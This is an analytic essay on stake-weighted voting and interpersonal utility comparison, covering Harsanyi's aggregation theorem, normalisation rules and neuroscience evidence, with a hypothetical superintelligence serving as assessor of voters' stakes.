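Angell and Huseby object that this approach confuses how much a decision affects people with how well off they are. They read Brighouse and Fleurbaey as measuring a stake by how far a person falls short of what justice would give them, so that someone slightly deprived but hardly affected could outweigh someone whose whole future depended on the vote. The formula in the theorem does not work that way. With the square root again, a person who would fall from 100 to 64 has a weight of 2, while a poorer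 person who would fall from 81 to 80 has a weight of 0.06. Someone the choice does not affect has a weight of zero, however poor they are.

Two of their other objections are stronger. Badly off people might use their extra votes to elect someone whose policies make them worse off, which would give them still more votes at the next election. And people disagree about what justice requires, so building one theory of justice into the weights settles a question that everybody should have had a say in.

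Angell and Huseby can't entirely avoid the second problem themselves. They assume that any sensible version of the all-affected principle would exclude offensive interests, such as an interest in harming others, and somebody has to decide which interests count as offensive. They also say that autonomy matters more for people who have little of it, which gives the badly off a form of priority.

### Equal standing

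The philosophers Elizabeth Anderson and Niko Kolodny object that unequal votes would make people's relations unequal, whatever the results. *Can Relational Egalitarians Supply Both an Account of Justice and an Account* (Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen 2025) places both among those who value democracy because it is part of what it means to relate as equals. On this view, a citizen with half a vote has a lower rank, like someone who has to use a separate entrance.

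*Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism* answers that people with different voting weights can still relate as moral and social equals, and that unequal weights are sometimes more just. Berndt Rasmussen adds that the rule is equal in one respect, since every unit of stake gets the same vote. Both replies are convincing when a person's weight is low for some decisions and high for others, but less convincing for somebody like C, whose weight would nearly always be low.

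Thomas Christiano, another philosopher, defends equal votes but leaves more room for exceptions. In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* (2011), he says that an equal say is especially suitable where people have equal stakes. He thinks stakes are often equal within a modern state, because nearly all of everyone's basic interests depend on the same laws, courts and schools. He calls such a society a common world and guesses that it typically includes 80% to 90% of a state's population. He thinks people in different countries don't affect one another enough to share a common world. So his argument gives little support to equal votes when all of humanity decides something that would mainly affect a few countries.

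Christiano also says that equal votes don't always make people equals. If a sizable group almost never gets its way, he thinks the majority's decisions lose their authority, and he suggests giving the group partial self-government or strong rights to be consulted. The forty would be such a group if the sixty outvoted them on everything.

But he also requires that people be able to see that their society treats them as equals. Under one person, one vote, they can see this easily because everyone has one vote. If a long calculation gives someone a weight of 0.37, that weight may be fair, but the person can't easily tell whether it is.

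People may be less attached to equal votes than philosophers fear. Berndt Rasmussen describes an experiment by Dimdins and colleagues (2011) in which participants ranked voting schemes for an imaginary city deciding whether to allow a construction project. The residents differed in how close they lived to the site or in how much the value of their homes would change. Participants preferred schemes that gave more votes to residents with more at stake. However, the choice was hypothetical, and participants did not stand to lose any votes of their own.

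### Education and wealth

Weighted voting has a bad reputation partly because of John Stuart Mill, who wanted to give educated people several votes each. He thought they understood the issues better and could judge more impartially. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject his scheme because knowing more doesn't give anyone the right to represent other people's interests, and educated people may not want to advance those interests. Experts can still influence a vote by persuading the voters.

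Guerrero explains in *Power Inversion Democracy* why some unequal votes are insulting and others are not. Mill's scheme is insulting because it implies that some people's personal qualities entitle them to more power. Guerrero's proposal gives less weight to the votes of people who already have more economic, social and intellectual influence, and anybody's weight would change if their influence did. In one version for 100 million voters, each of the least influential million has a vote of strength 100 and each of the most influential million has a vote of strength 1. Weighting by stake is not insulting by this standard either, since a low weight means only that the decision affects that person's life less.

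A more serious worry is that weighting votes by stake would favour the rich, because they have more to lose. If banning a factory would cost its owner $50 million, the owner might outweigh the whole neighbourhood. Angell and Huseby say that this need not follow, because the amount of money at stake is a poor guide to the strength of the interest. A group of poor people who would lose a place central to their way of life could have more at stake than a billionaire with one investment among many. Angell and Huseby do concede that some rich people, because they have many interests, would have more influence in total than some poor people.

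Brighouse and Fleurbaey, like Berndt Rasmussen, point to companies as a place where weighted voting already works, because shareholders have votes in proportion to their shares. But shares are a bad measure of stake as Brighouse and Fleurbaey define it. Suppose a decision would cut a company's share price by 10%. An investor with $1 billion, of which $100 million is in the company, would lose 1% of their wealth. A pensioner with $100,000, half of it in the company, would lose 5%. If the value of a dollar is inversely proportional to a person's wealth, the pensioner has about five times as much at stake, but the investor has 2,000 times as many votes. Employees who might lose their jobs have no votes unless they own shares, and anyone with money can buy more votes. Shareholder voting shows that people will accept unequal votes, but votes meant to reflect stake can easily end up reflecting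 money instead.

### Heavier votes for the young

Age is easier to measure than most stakes. The philosopher William MacAskill has suggested giving voters aged 18 to 27 six times the weight of those aged 68 and over, with equal steps in between. In the United States, this would lower the weighted median age of voters from 55 to 40. He mainly hopes it would make politics more long-term, though he doubts that planning an extra decade or two ahead would do much for the very distant future.

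Angell argues that younger people's votes should count for more because they have more at stake. Some voters will die before the next election, so the new parliament's laws will affect them for less time. Its decisions also limit what later parliaments can do, as Brexit did, and young people will live with more of those limits. Angell uses this against Christiano's argument for equal votes, saying that even if everyone's interests depend on the same institutions, stakes are equal only among people who will live with those institutions for equally long.

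An anonymous reviewer objected that people have more at stake in their last election, because its result will affect them for the rest of their lives. In reply, Angell compares two people who are alike except that one dies at the end of a parliamentary term and the other a few weeks into the next. It would be strange to give only the first person a heavier vote at the start of the earlier term.

A stronger objection is that people who expect to die young, often because of poverty, would get fewer votes. Angell answers that everyone could have the same total over a lifetime, with shorter-lived people casting more votes in each election. That would work, but it relies on the equal lifetime total that Angell and Huseby had rejected. MacAskill's simpler scheme also helps people who die young. Someone who votes from 18 to 47 would have 71% of the lifetime weight of someone who votes until 77,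 compared with 50% under equal votes.

*Too old to vote?*, by Poama and Volacu, concludes that age-weighting would be nearly impossible to apply and would not work reliably across political systems. It may be easier to apply than that, since most governments know how old their voters are. But age is only a rough guide to what people stand to lose. An 80-year-old who depends on a public hospital may lose far more from its closure than a healthy 20-year-old.

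### A superintelligence as the assessor

Instead of relying on rough guides such as age, a superintelligence could estimate each person's stake in the choice between each pair of options. This would remove most of the practical difficulties, but it would make Christiano's test harder to pass, because the forty would have to trust weights they couldn't check. The weights could also reveal private information. If a 30-year-old's vote became much lighter, the neighbours might guess that the superintelligence expected an early death.

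Guerrero faces a similar choice between detailed scores and a few broad categories when measuring influence. Broad categories are less accurate but protect privacy better. For the permanent change, the superintelligence could give a weight of 3 to everyone who lives within a certain distance and a weight of 1 to everyone else. People could check their weight on a map and argue about what the distance should be.

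Whoever sets the weights has great power over the result. The change passes if each of the forty has a weight below 1.5 and fails if the weight is above that, so an assessor who wanted a particular outcome might need to make only a small adjustment. An estimate of stakes measures how much a result matters to people, not which result they want, so people would still choose which result to support. But the estimate depends on a view of what is good for people, and if the superintelligence uses its own view, it is no longer simply deferring.

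The problem is worst for a change that can't be undone. If it affects the present generation and 20 future ones of the same size equally, the future generations have about 95% of the total stake. A trustee with their votes would decide the matter alone, so if the superintelligence were the trustee, the votes of living people would hardly matter. Without a trustee, the principle would leave out nearly everyone it is supposed to protect.

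People could set the weights themselves. Berndt Rasmussen describes a two-stage rule by David Heyd and Uzi Segal in which everyone proposes a weight for every voter, then votes with the average of the weights proposed for them. If the 100 people were honest and well informed, the forty would get 3 each and win. But if each side proposed a weight of 1 for its own members and 0 for its opponents, each of the sixty would get 0.6 and each of the forty 0.4, and the change would pass by 36 to 16.

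Tanasoca, in *Proportionality in its place*, considers leaving the votes equal and having people weigh one another's interests before they vote. A superintelligence could help by showing each of the sixty what the change would do to the forty. The change would be defeated if only 11 of the sixty switched their votes. This approach keeps everyone's standing equal and needs no official weights, but it protects the forty only if enough of the sixty are willing to vote against their own interests.

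All these methods, including private reflection, assume that a loss to one person can be larger than a gain to another. The theorem assumes this by putting everyone's interests on the same scale. A superintelligence might forecast exactly how the change would affect each of the 100 people and still have to justify giving the forty a weight of 3.

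## Whether strength of preference can be compared between people

A superintelligence that gives each of the forty people a vote of weight 3 is claiming that each stands to lose three times as much as each of the sixty stands to gain. Economists have argued for about a century over whether any evidence could support such a claim.

### What choices reveal

Suppose Rosa is one of the sixty and Karl is one of the forty. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to work out a person's cardinal preferences from choices between gambles. Suppose Rosa's utility is 0 for leaving the place alone and 10 for a large prize. If she is indifferent between getting the change for certain and a one in ten chance of the prize, with the place otherwise left alone, the change is worth 1 to her. If her choices are consistent, enough of these gambles determine how large each gap in her preferences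 is relative to the others.

But the zero point and the unit are still arbitrary. If the utilities u fit a person's choices, so do

a + b·u,

where a is any number and b is any positive number. Changing a moves the zero point, and changing b changes the unit.

The zero point of each person's scale doesn't affect the sum of people's gains and losses, because it cancels out of each one, but the unit can reverse the result. On the scales used so far, the change loses by 120 to 60. Multiplying the utilities of Rosa and six other supporters by ten raises the supporters' total to 53 + 70 = 123, so the change passes, even though all seven would still make the same choices.

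### Which comparisons each rule needs

List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, distinguishes three kinds of comparison between people, and different rules need different kinds. The first compares the sizes of people's gains and losses. The second compares their levels, meaning how well off each person is. The third uses a zero point with the same meaning for everyone, such as a line between pleasure and pain.

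| Rule | What it compares between people |
|---|---|
| Majority rule | Nothing |
| Choose the largest total | Gains and losses |
| Help the worst-off person first | Levels |
| Add up the square roots of people's levels | Levels, gains and losses, and the zero point |

The square root appeared earlier as a way to give priority to the badly off. When the sixty started at a level of 1 and the forty at 100, the change passed by about 24.9 to 6.0. Adding 100 to everyone's level leaves gains, losses and differences between people unchanged, but the change then fails by about 4.3 to 3.0. The rule therefore gives no definite answer until someone defines a level of zero.

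Storable votes and quadratic voting can also be used without comparing strength of preference between people, but any claim that they raise total welfare depends on such comparisons. In *A welfarist critique of social choice theory*, Lehtinen argues that these comparisons are legitimate when judging voting rules.

With three or more options, avoiding comparisons has a further cost. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem concerns methods of turning individual preferences into a consistent group ranking. It sets four conditions:

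- The method works whatever people's preferences are.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rate those two.
- No single person always gets their way.

No method that uses only people's rankings can meet all four conditions. List explains that cardinal preferences don't help by themselves, but that any one of the three kinds of comparison makes a solution possible. The theorem does not affect a vote on the permanent change alone, because majority rule meets the conditions when there are only two options.

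### Desire, feeling and welfare

*Two Platitudes about Interpersonal Comparisons* points out that we have to choose what to compare before asking whether we can compare it. Strength of desire, strength of feeling and effect on welfare are easy to confuse because they often go together. But a smoker may crave a cigarette, hardly enjoy it and be worse off for having smoked it.

*The impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons* summarises the philosopher Daniel Hausman's account, in which a preference is satisfied when the world is as the person prefers, whether or not the person feels satisfied. If Karl wants the place to stay the same after his death, his preference could be satisfied when he is no longer there to enjoy it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* also notes that utilities derived from choices need not measure happiness.

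Feelings can also be a poor guide to welfare, because people get used to their circumstances. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, contrasts a happy slave with a spoiled, self-pitying millionaire. A perfect measure of happiness would rate the slave higher, but many people would say the slave's life was going worse.

So a superintelligence could correctly measure how strongly Karl desires an outcome, how much it would affect his welfare, and how strongly he feels about it, and get three different numbers. The first is closest to what this report has called intensity, and the second is closest to stake. If Karl is stoical, the third might give him a much lower weight than either.

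### The case that there is nothing to compare

The economist Lionel Robbins wrote in 1932 that "there is no way of comparing the satisfactions of two different people", because nobody can look into another person's mind. Arrow took a similar view when he published his theorem in 1951. William Stanley Jevons had already given the best argument for this view. He wrote that one mind may, for all we know, be a thousand times more sensitive than another, and that if it were more sensitive to everything in the same proportion, nobody could discover the difference.

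If Rosa were such a person, her gain alone would outweigh the combined losses of the forty. She would still make the same choices, because she only weighs her own feelings against one another.

This shows that choices fit many different scales. To conclude that there is nothing to compare, a sceptic also needs to show that no further fact makes one scale correct. List distinguishes these two claims by calling comparisons underdetermined if the evidence doesn't settle them, and indeterminate if there is also no fact to settle. Many economists inferred from the first claim alone that strength of preference can't be compared between people at all.

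They did so partly under the influence of logical positivism, a philosophy that treated claims about the world as meaningless unless observation could test them. Comparisons had been an accepted part of the economic case for welfare policies until the early twentieth century, according to *Value Judgements, Positivism and Utility Comparisons in Economics* (2022). Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, argues that positivism did welfare economics great harm. He thinks it led Arrow to make the mistake of adopting the third condition of his theorem, and led most economists to misinterpret the result.

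Sceptics also have to explain some comparisons that seem obvious. Queen Victoria was better off than an average Roman slave, as Greaves and Lederman point out, and the difference between their lives was greater than the difference an extra scoop of ice cream makes to a child. If comparisons have no factual content, neither statement is a fact. A sceptic can reply that both statements express our values, which is close to Robbins's own view. Pivato notes that Robbins called comparisons purely normative but still thought normative analysis had an important role in economics.

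### The case that comparisons report facts

The economist John Harsanyi argued that scientists shouldn't assume hidden differences without a reason, so if two people have similar preferences and react in similar ways, scientists shouldn't suppose that one of them feels a thousand times more. List compares this to translation. The philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a speaker of an unknown language who says "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and Quine thought no evidence could decide between them. People still translate successfully by choosing the simpler interpretation.

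Harsanyi's argument is convincing for people who are alike, but it is less helpful for Rosa and Karl if they react differently. Suppose Karl weeps at the thought of the change and Rosa only smiles. He may feel more than she does, or he may show his feelings more readily. The principle that similar people have similar feelings doesn't give us a way to compare the strength of feeling behind such different reactions.

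Ordinary people make these conversions all the time, and the philosopher Goldman's *Simulation and interpersonal utility* (1995) offers an explanation of how. According to *Simulation theory and interpersonal utility comparisons reconsidered* (2014), Goldman claimed that people compare others by simulating their mental states, and that this method is reliable. But people could use the method even if it is unreliable. Rosa may imagine Karl's loss vividly and still misjudge it because she imagines it with her own tastes. Simulation is probably most reliable between similar people, which is also where Harsanyi's principle works best.

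In *Interpersonal Comparisons of the Good*, Coakley holds that comparisons between people are possible but that it is difficult to know enough to make them. If that is right, a superintelligence would have a great advantage, because it could know much more about people than they know about one another.

### Imagining an exchange of places

Harsanyi also proposed a way of deriving comparisons from preferences alone. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons* (Adler 2014) describes how an observer ranks possible lives by imagining being the people who lead them. Rosa, for example, could ask whether she would rather be a supporter who never gets the change or an opponent who has to live with it, taking on that person's tastes in each case. Philosophers call the answer an extended preference. Both lives are on one scale because one person has ranked them, and her preferences between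 gambles over lives can show how large the gaps are.

But this is Rosa's scale, and Karl might rank the same lives differently. Harsanyi thought this disagreement would disappear if the description of each life included everything that had caused the person's tastes. The philosopher Broome argues that this confuses what causes a preference with what the preference is about.

*Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman, 2016) illustrates the objection with an example of Broome's. Olga values understanding more than money, while Neil values money more. Olga would rather be an academic who loves academic life than a banker who loves earning a high salary. Learning what kind of upbringing makes someone love a high salary doesn't change her preference, because her own upbringing still shapes what she values.

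Greaves and Lederman accept that it makes sense to say that John would prefer being Queen Victoria to being Spartacus, although he can never act on this extended preference. They object to using such preferences to rescue the theory that a person's life goes well to the extent that it satisfies that person's own preferences. They argue that every version of this attempt runs into one of three problems.

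If people's extended preferences differ, some rule has to combine them, and the combined ranking may override people's preferences about their own lives. Suppose Makena prefers meat to fish, but most people who imagine being Makena would rather have the fish. Fish could then rank as better for her.

A stricter rule would call one life at least as good as another only if every rational, well-informed person agreed. Under this rule, one person who thought education was a curse could block the judgement that more education makes a life better. Among millions of people, somebody would object to almost any comparison.

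The remaining option is to claim that fully informed and rational people would all agree. What Robert would rationally prefer could then depend on whether Sarah exists, even if he has no interest in her. The theory also becomes circular, since what makes a life better is that rational people prefer it, and people count as rational only if they prefer the better life.

These are serious problems for Harsanyi's proposal, but they don't show that comparisons are impossible. Greaves and Lederman think some comparisons are plainly true and suggest looking for another basis for them. One possibility is that strength of desire is a basic fact that can be compared between people and doesn't have to be derived from anyone's ranking. They say few people have explored this idea.

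The exchange of places is also hard to use in a vote, because the 100 people might disagree about whether a disappointed supporter or a defeated opponent has the worse life. They would then need a way to combine their answers. If each answer counted equally, the sixty could control how much the forty's losses matter.

### The case that comparisons are partly moral

According to an article on Econlib, an outsider's comparisons between people are moral opinions about what society should be like. In its example, a poor man is given money and spends it on three jugs of milk. An observer who thinks this should change their opinion of the gift is probably relying on a view of what poor people ought to consume.

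That goes too far if it means that facts are irrelevant, since the man's hunger affects what the milk is worth to him. But the facts don't determine which of his desires should count. Pivato mentions "laundered" preferences, which leave out repugnant desires such as sadism and overrule those of people who are suicidally depressed. Two people who agreed about what a sadist feels could still disagree about whether to count those feelings.

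Moral judgements also affect which measure to use. Suppose the forty have lost so many votes that they now expect little, and the change would hardly upset them. Someone who cares about feelings would give them less weight than before, but someone who cares about fairness might say that their resignation is a reason to protect them. Learning more about the forty's minds would not settle that disagreement.

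List shows that moral assumptions can help us compare strength of preference between people even if there is no fact about whose feelings are stronger. For example, a group could decide that moving from severe deprivation to having plenty should count as the same gain for everybody. Together with each person's choices between gambles, this fixes a common unit. There are several other ways to put people on the same scale, and different ways can favour different people.

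### Rough comparisons

The economist Amartya Sen asked whether Nero's gain from the burning of Rome could have outweighed the losses of all the other Romans. Most people can answer without knowing exactly how much each person gained or lost. As Pivato explains, Sen proposed allowing a range of possible weights for each person's utilities and accepting a conclusion only if it holds throughout the range.

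In the running example, suppose one supporter's unit equals r of an opponent's units. The change raises the total only if 60r is greater than 120, that is, if r is above 2. If everyone agrees that r is between 0.5 and 1.5, the change lowers the total and nobody needs to know r more exactly. If r could be as high as 3, the comparison is inconclusive.

Rough comparisons can be more useful in a large group than between two people, because independent errors tend to cancel out. Suppose an assessor doubles or halves each person's unit at random. The sixty's total would average 75 and the forty's 150, and the change would still fail almost every time. Errors that affect a whole side are much more dangerous. If the forty came from a culture that discourages showing distress, and the assessor underestimated all their losses by more than half, the change would wrongly pass.

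Pivato gives two arguments that we can make at least rough comparisons between people. The first is an extreme case in which Zara, her family and her friends are healthy and safe, while Juan and the people close to him are suffering in a concentration camp. On any reasonable understanding of welfare, Zara is better off. Comparisons this crude are enough for some important decisions, such as whether to pay for disaster relief or to quarantine a few people to stop a deadly plague.

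The second argument is that people already compare different minds when they compare their own past, present and future selves. A woman may remember enjoying the piano less as a teenager than she does now, and people save money because they expect it to do their future selves more good. Education, therapy and age can change people so much that comparing an earlier self with a later one is rather like comparing two people. Pivato argues that if we can do that, we can probably compare ourselves with at least some others.

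The analogy is imperfect because people remember being their earlier selves but not being one another. Still, it suggests a method. Pivato considers a model in which each person can accurately compare minds similar to their own, and shows how to combine these local comparisons into a general system if they are consistent. Rosa might be able to compare herself with a neighbour, who could compare himself with somebody more like Karl, and so on. But even small errors could compound. If each of 100 links overstated the next person's unit by 5%, the last comparison would be wrong by a factor of about 130.

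### What brain scans have measured

In *Using Neural Measures of Economic Value to Solve the Public Goods Free-Rider Problem*, Krajbich and colleagues (2009) used brain scans to discourage people in groups from lying about how much they valued a shared benefit. Each group was deciding whether to pay for the benefit, which gives members a reason to understate its value so that others pay more of the cost.

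While each participant lay in a scanner, the experimenters told them whether the benefit was worth a low amount to them ($0 to $2) or a high amount ($8 to $10). Participants then reported whether their value was low or high. A computer program also guessed this from their brain activity, and participants whose reports didn't match the guess paid a higher tax.

The program was right only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. But the ten participants had heard that it was about 60% accurate in an earlier test, and they told the truth in nearly every round. The groups achieved 93% of the best possible total gain, compared with 23% for the best method that used reports alone. A weak signal was enough because it meant participants could expect to lose by lying. Caltech reported that Antonio Rangel, one of the experimenters, could imagine scanning a random sample of people to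 decide whether to build a highway, instead of holding a vote.

The experiment shows how a superintelligence might deter exaggeration, but it did not compare strength of feeling. The experimenters assigned every value in dollars and treated a dollar as worth the same to everyone. If one participant had cared ten times as much about money as another, the same result would still have counted as best.

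Stauffer, Lak and Schultz (2014), in *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*, estimated utility curves for two monkeys from their choices between gambles and found that each monkey's dopamine responses followed its curve. This is good evidence that the gaps between an individual's utilities correspond to something physical, but matching a monkey's dopamine responses to its own choices doesn't show whether it wanted the rewards more than the other monkey did.

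Equal brain activity in two people may also not mean equal desire, because the same signal may mean different things in each of them. *Neural reward system reflects individual value comparison strategy in cost-benefit decisions* (Le Houcq Corbi and Soutschek, 2024) found that some people seem to weigh up each option as a whole, while others compare options feature by feature. Activity in the striatum, a region involved in reward, followed whichever method best explained the person's choices.

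Strength of preference may be especially hard to measure on public questions. In *The Measurement of Subjective Value and Its Relation to Contingent Valuation*, Khaw, Grab and colleagues (2015) asked people to put a value on environmental proposals. The answers did not correlate with activity in the brain areas that track the value of more familiar goods. In some participants, they correlated with activity in an area associated with cognitive control. Voting on a change to a shared place is more like valuing an environmental proposal than choosing between snacks, so we might learn little about Karl's opposition to the change from a scanner that could measure his appetite.

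*Neural reward representations enable utilitarian welfare maximization* (2024) examined comparisons between people by scanning the brains of those making them. Participants learned other people's preferences by watching their choices, then made decisions that affected those people. The participants behaved as if they had put everyone's preferences on a common scale, and the researchers found signs of that scale in a brain region that also responds to reward. This supports Goldman's claim that people make such comparisons, but it doesn't show that the scale was right.

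JST's *Maximizing well-being and agency on the basis of interpersonal comparison* (2023) describes a Japanese research project that plans to combine several physical measures into a way of comparing pleasure between people. The eventual plan is to estimate utility from camera data and use it to evaluate transport policies. The paper also states that behaviour alone can't support such comparisons and that no scientific method for making them existed at the time. Better scanners would reduce noise and show more detail, but the researchers would still need a reason to think that the same measurement means the same amount of pleasure in everybody.

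### What perfect knowledge would settle

Suppose a superintelligence could predict every choice that Rosa and Karl would ever make. The predictions would show how strong each person's preferences are relative to their other preferences, but not whether Rosa's are stronger than Karl's, because multiplying all of either person's utilities by ten would leave every prediction unchanged.

Predicting people's behaviour might not even reveal what they want. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a result by Armstrong and Mindermann about inferring preferences from behaviour. A person's actions are consistent with trying to get what they want, but also with wanting the opposite and always choosing badly. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't rule out the absurd one. The paper adds that people often construct their preferences from their reasons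 and values when they have to choose. Karl may have no exact strength of preference until somebody asks, and his answer may depend on the question. A superintelligence could know his answer to every version of the question and still have to decide which one to use.

Full knowledge of both brains would allow a more direct comparison. Suppose the superintelligence finds a pattern of brain activity whose strength depends only on how much better one outcome is than another for the person. Suppose also that Karl's response to being spared the change is as strong as Rosa's response to winning a particular prize. If Rosa is indifferent between getting the change for certain and having a one-in-three chance of the prize, the prize is worth three times as much to her as the change. Karl's loss from the change is therefore three times Rosa's gain.

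This argument assumes that equal brain activity means equal utility in both people. List shows that a sceptic can still multiply Rosa's utilities by ten if they also assume that her brain produces a tenth as much activity per unit of utility. The two changes cancel out, so the data fit as well as before. More data of the same kind can't rule out the sceptic's assumptions.

If one person's feelings can in fact be stronger than another's, a superintelligence might have good grounds for rejecting the sceptic's version. It could develop a theory of how brains produce feelings, test it on many individuals, and find that nothing in Rosa's brain could make her feel ten times as much. The theory would have to cover brains that differ in size, structure and history. This approach seems most promising for physical pain, because human brains probably produce it in similar ways. It seems less promising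 for the strength of someone's wish that a place should stay the same after they die.

If there is no fact about how strengths of preference compare between people, a superintelligence could not discover one. It could still report which conclusions depend on the choice of scale. For example, it could tell the 100 people that the change lowers the total unless one unit of a supporter's preference counts for more than two of an opponent's, and that every scale they consider reasonable puts this ratio below two. If reasonable scales led to different conclusions, someone would have to choose a scale.

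If these comparisons are partly moral judgments, better information would reduce the disagreement but not end it. The superintelligence might establish that Karl's distress is real, that he has learned to expect little, and that the change would damage his health without his noticing. People would still have to decide whether to count his distress, his desires or his health. If the superintelligence made that choice for them, it would no longer be deferring. If they made it by an equal vote, the sixty could choose whichever measure gave the forty the least weight.

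## Putting everyone's preferences on one scale

Even if there is no fact about how Rosa's unit of utility compares with Karl's, a superintelligence that defers to both of them needs some rule for combining what they want. A theorem that John Harsanyi proved in 1955 excludes many possible rules. But it leaves open how much weight each person gets, and in the running example those weights determine whether the change passes.

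### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem is about lotteries, meaning options that lead to different outcomes with known probabilities. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states its three assumptions roughly as follows:

- Each person ranks lotteries by expected utility, the average utility of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities.
- The group's ranking of lotteries works in the same way.
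- If everyone thinks one lottery is at least as good as another, it ranks at least as high for the group. If someone also thinks it is better, it ranks higher.

Harsanyi showed that the group must then rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities,

W(x) = w₁·u₁(x) + w₂·u₂(x) + … + wₙ·uₙ(x),

where uᵢ(x) is person i's utility from option x and each weight wᵢ is a positive number.

In outline, the proof starts with two lotteries that give every person the same expected utility. Nobody prefers either one, so the group must be indifferent too. The group's score for an option therefore depends only on the individual utilities. A coin toss between two options gives each person the average of their two utilities, and it must also give the group the average of its two scores. A score that always averages in this way must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant that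 doesn't affect the ranking.

A rule that breaks this pattern can override a unanimous wish. Suppose a superintelligence tries to make the worse-off of two people as well off as possible. Option P gives Rosa 1 and Karl 0, option Q gives Rosa 0 and Karl 1, and option R gives each of them 0.4. P and Q each score 0, and R scores 0.4. A coin toss between P and Q also scores 0, because one person ends up with 0 either way, so the superintelligence chooses R. Rosa and Karl would both prefer the toss, which gives each of them an expected 0.5.

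*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* uses this kind of conflict to argue that an AI serving all of humanity should maximise a weighted sum, because adding a separate term for equality risks the AI making a choice everyone opposes. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer.)

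However, any positive weights satisfy the assumptions. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) notes that whenever an outcome can't be improved for one person without harming another, some set of weights makes it the best. Passing the change and leaving the place alone both fit that description, so the theorem excludes neither. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) says that a theory is incomplete if it leaves the choice of weights to its user, and that such a theory sometimes gives no guidance at all.

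Giving everyone a weight of 1 doesn't help, because each person's unit is arbitrary. As *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) explains, the theorem can't guarantee equal weights unless the size of each person's units has a meaning.

Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected on different grounds. Harsanyi's utilities come from choices between gambles, and they saw no reason to think that adding up these utilities amounts to adding up well-being. Greaves replies that "well-being" had no exact numerical meaning before decision theory, so Harsanyi was making a vague term precise rather than confusing one quantity with another. If Greaves is right, the dispute is largely about words. It also concerns only the scale within one person's life, and Greaves deliberately sets aside comparisons between people.

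The assumption about the group's ranking is more doubtful. A commenter on the CEV post imagines two people, one who wants to turn 90% of the universe into paperclips and one who wants to turn 90% of it into staples. If they fight, each has a 30% chance of winning. A coin toss would give each a 50% chance, but a guaranteed win for either would leave the other with nothing. A weighted sum can never rank the toss above both guaranteed wins, because the toss's score is the average of theirs. So an AI that refuses to leave either person worse off than fighting would must break one of Harsanyi's assumptions. Another commenter was content for people with such all-or-nothing desires to lose out. That seems too dismissive, since ordinary people are in the same position when a permanent change has no halfway version.

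### Range, variance and mean difference

One way to fix the weights is normalisation, which rescales each person's utilities so that they all have the same spread. There are several ways to measure spread. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, compare them. They write mainly about one person who is torn between moral theories, but they think their arguments also bear on comparisons between people. Three of the rules matter most here:

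- Range normalisation divides a person's utilities by the gap between their best and worst options. It is also known as the zero-to-one rule, because the worst option can then score 0 and the best 1.
- Variance normalisation divides by the standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from the person's mean utility.
- Mean-difference normalisation divides by the average gap between two options, taken over all pairs.

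With only two options, each voter has a single gap in preference between them, and every normalisation rule makes that gap the same size for everyone. The change passes by 60 to 40, as it would under majority rule. Normalisation can protect the forty only if it also takes account of options that are not on the ballot.

Suppose there are six options for the shared place over the years: the permanent change, a café, a pond, a fence, a statue, or leaving it alone. Today's vote is only between the permanent change and leaving the place alone. Each of the sixty would gain 1 unit from the change, the café or the pond, and nothing from the other three. Each of the forty would lose 3 units from the change and neither gain nor lose from the other five.

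For the sixty, the range is 1, the standard deviation 0.5 and the mean difference 0.6. For the forty, the figures are 3, 1.12 and 1. Dividing by the range makes each supporter's gain and each opponent's loss equal to 1. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the gain 2 and the loss 2.68, and dividing by the mean difference makes the gain 1.67 and the loss 3. The last column of the table adds four possibilities, two that the sixty would like and two that they wouldn't, none of which matter to the forty.

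| Rule | Six possible options | Ten possible options |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Passes, 60 to 40 | Passes, 60 to 40 |
| Variance | Passes, 120 to 107 | Fails, 133 to 120 |
| Mean difference | Fails, 120 to 100 | Fails, 200 to 108 |

The range depends only on a person's best and worst options. The other two measures shrink when a person is indifferent between most of the options, so they give more weight to people who care about one thing and little else.

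Cotton-Barratt and colleagues judge the rules by whether they give everyone an "equal say", and object to range normalisation because it favours people who sort all options into two categories. In their example, Sophie has 99% confidence in a form of utilitarianism and 1% in a theory that forbids all lying. A murderer is at the door, and a lie would save her family. On a zero-to-one scale, the lie is as bad under the strict theory as ten billion lives of agony are under the utilitarian one, so her 1% confidence in the strict theory is enough to stop her from lying. In a vote, someone who found half of all options fine and the other half intolerable would have a similar advantage over people whose preferences are more graded.

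They also give two formal arguments. A person who was indifferent between all options would have no influence, so someone's say can be measured by how far their utilities are from complete indifference. If each option is a separate dimension and distance is measured as in ordinary geometry, giving everyone the same distance means giving their utilities the same standard deviation. (Voice credits also equalise this kind of distance, but over the questions on a ballot.) Other definitions of distance lead to range normalisation, or to a rule based on distances from the median.

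The second argument uses voting power. Giving everyone the same chance of being pivotal leads to mean-difference normalisation, while giving everyone the same expected benefit from their influence leads to variance normalisation. They conclude that variance normalisation is the best of these rules because it follows from what they consider the most natural version of each argument. This case is reasonable but not decisive, since it depends on the choice of geometry in the first argument and of what to equalise in the second.

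### Which options to count

Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, reach the zero-to-one rule instead. They keep Harsanyi's assumptions, require the rule to treat everyone alike, and relax one of Arrow's conditions. Their key idea is that an option shouldn't affect how the others rank if, for every person, it falls between the best and worst of them. Normalising by range meets this condition, but normalising by variance or mean difference doesn't. In the table, four options that nobody had strong feelings about reversed the result under variance normalisation.

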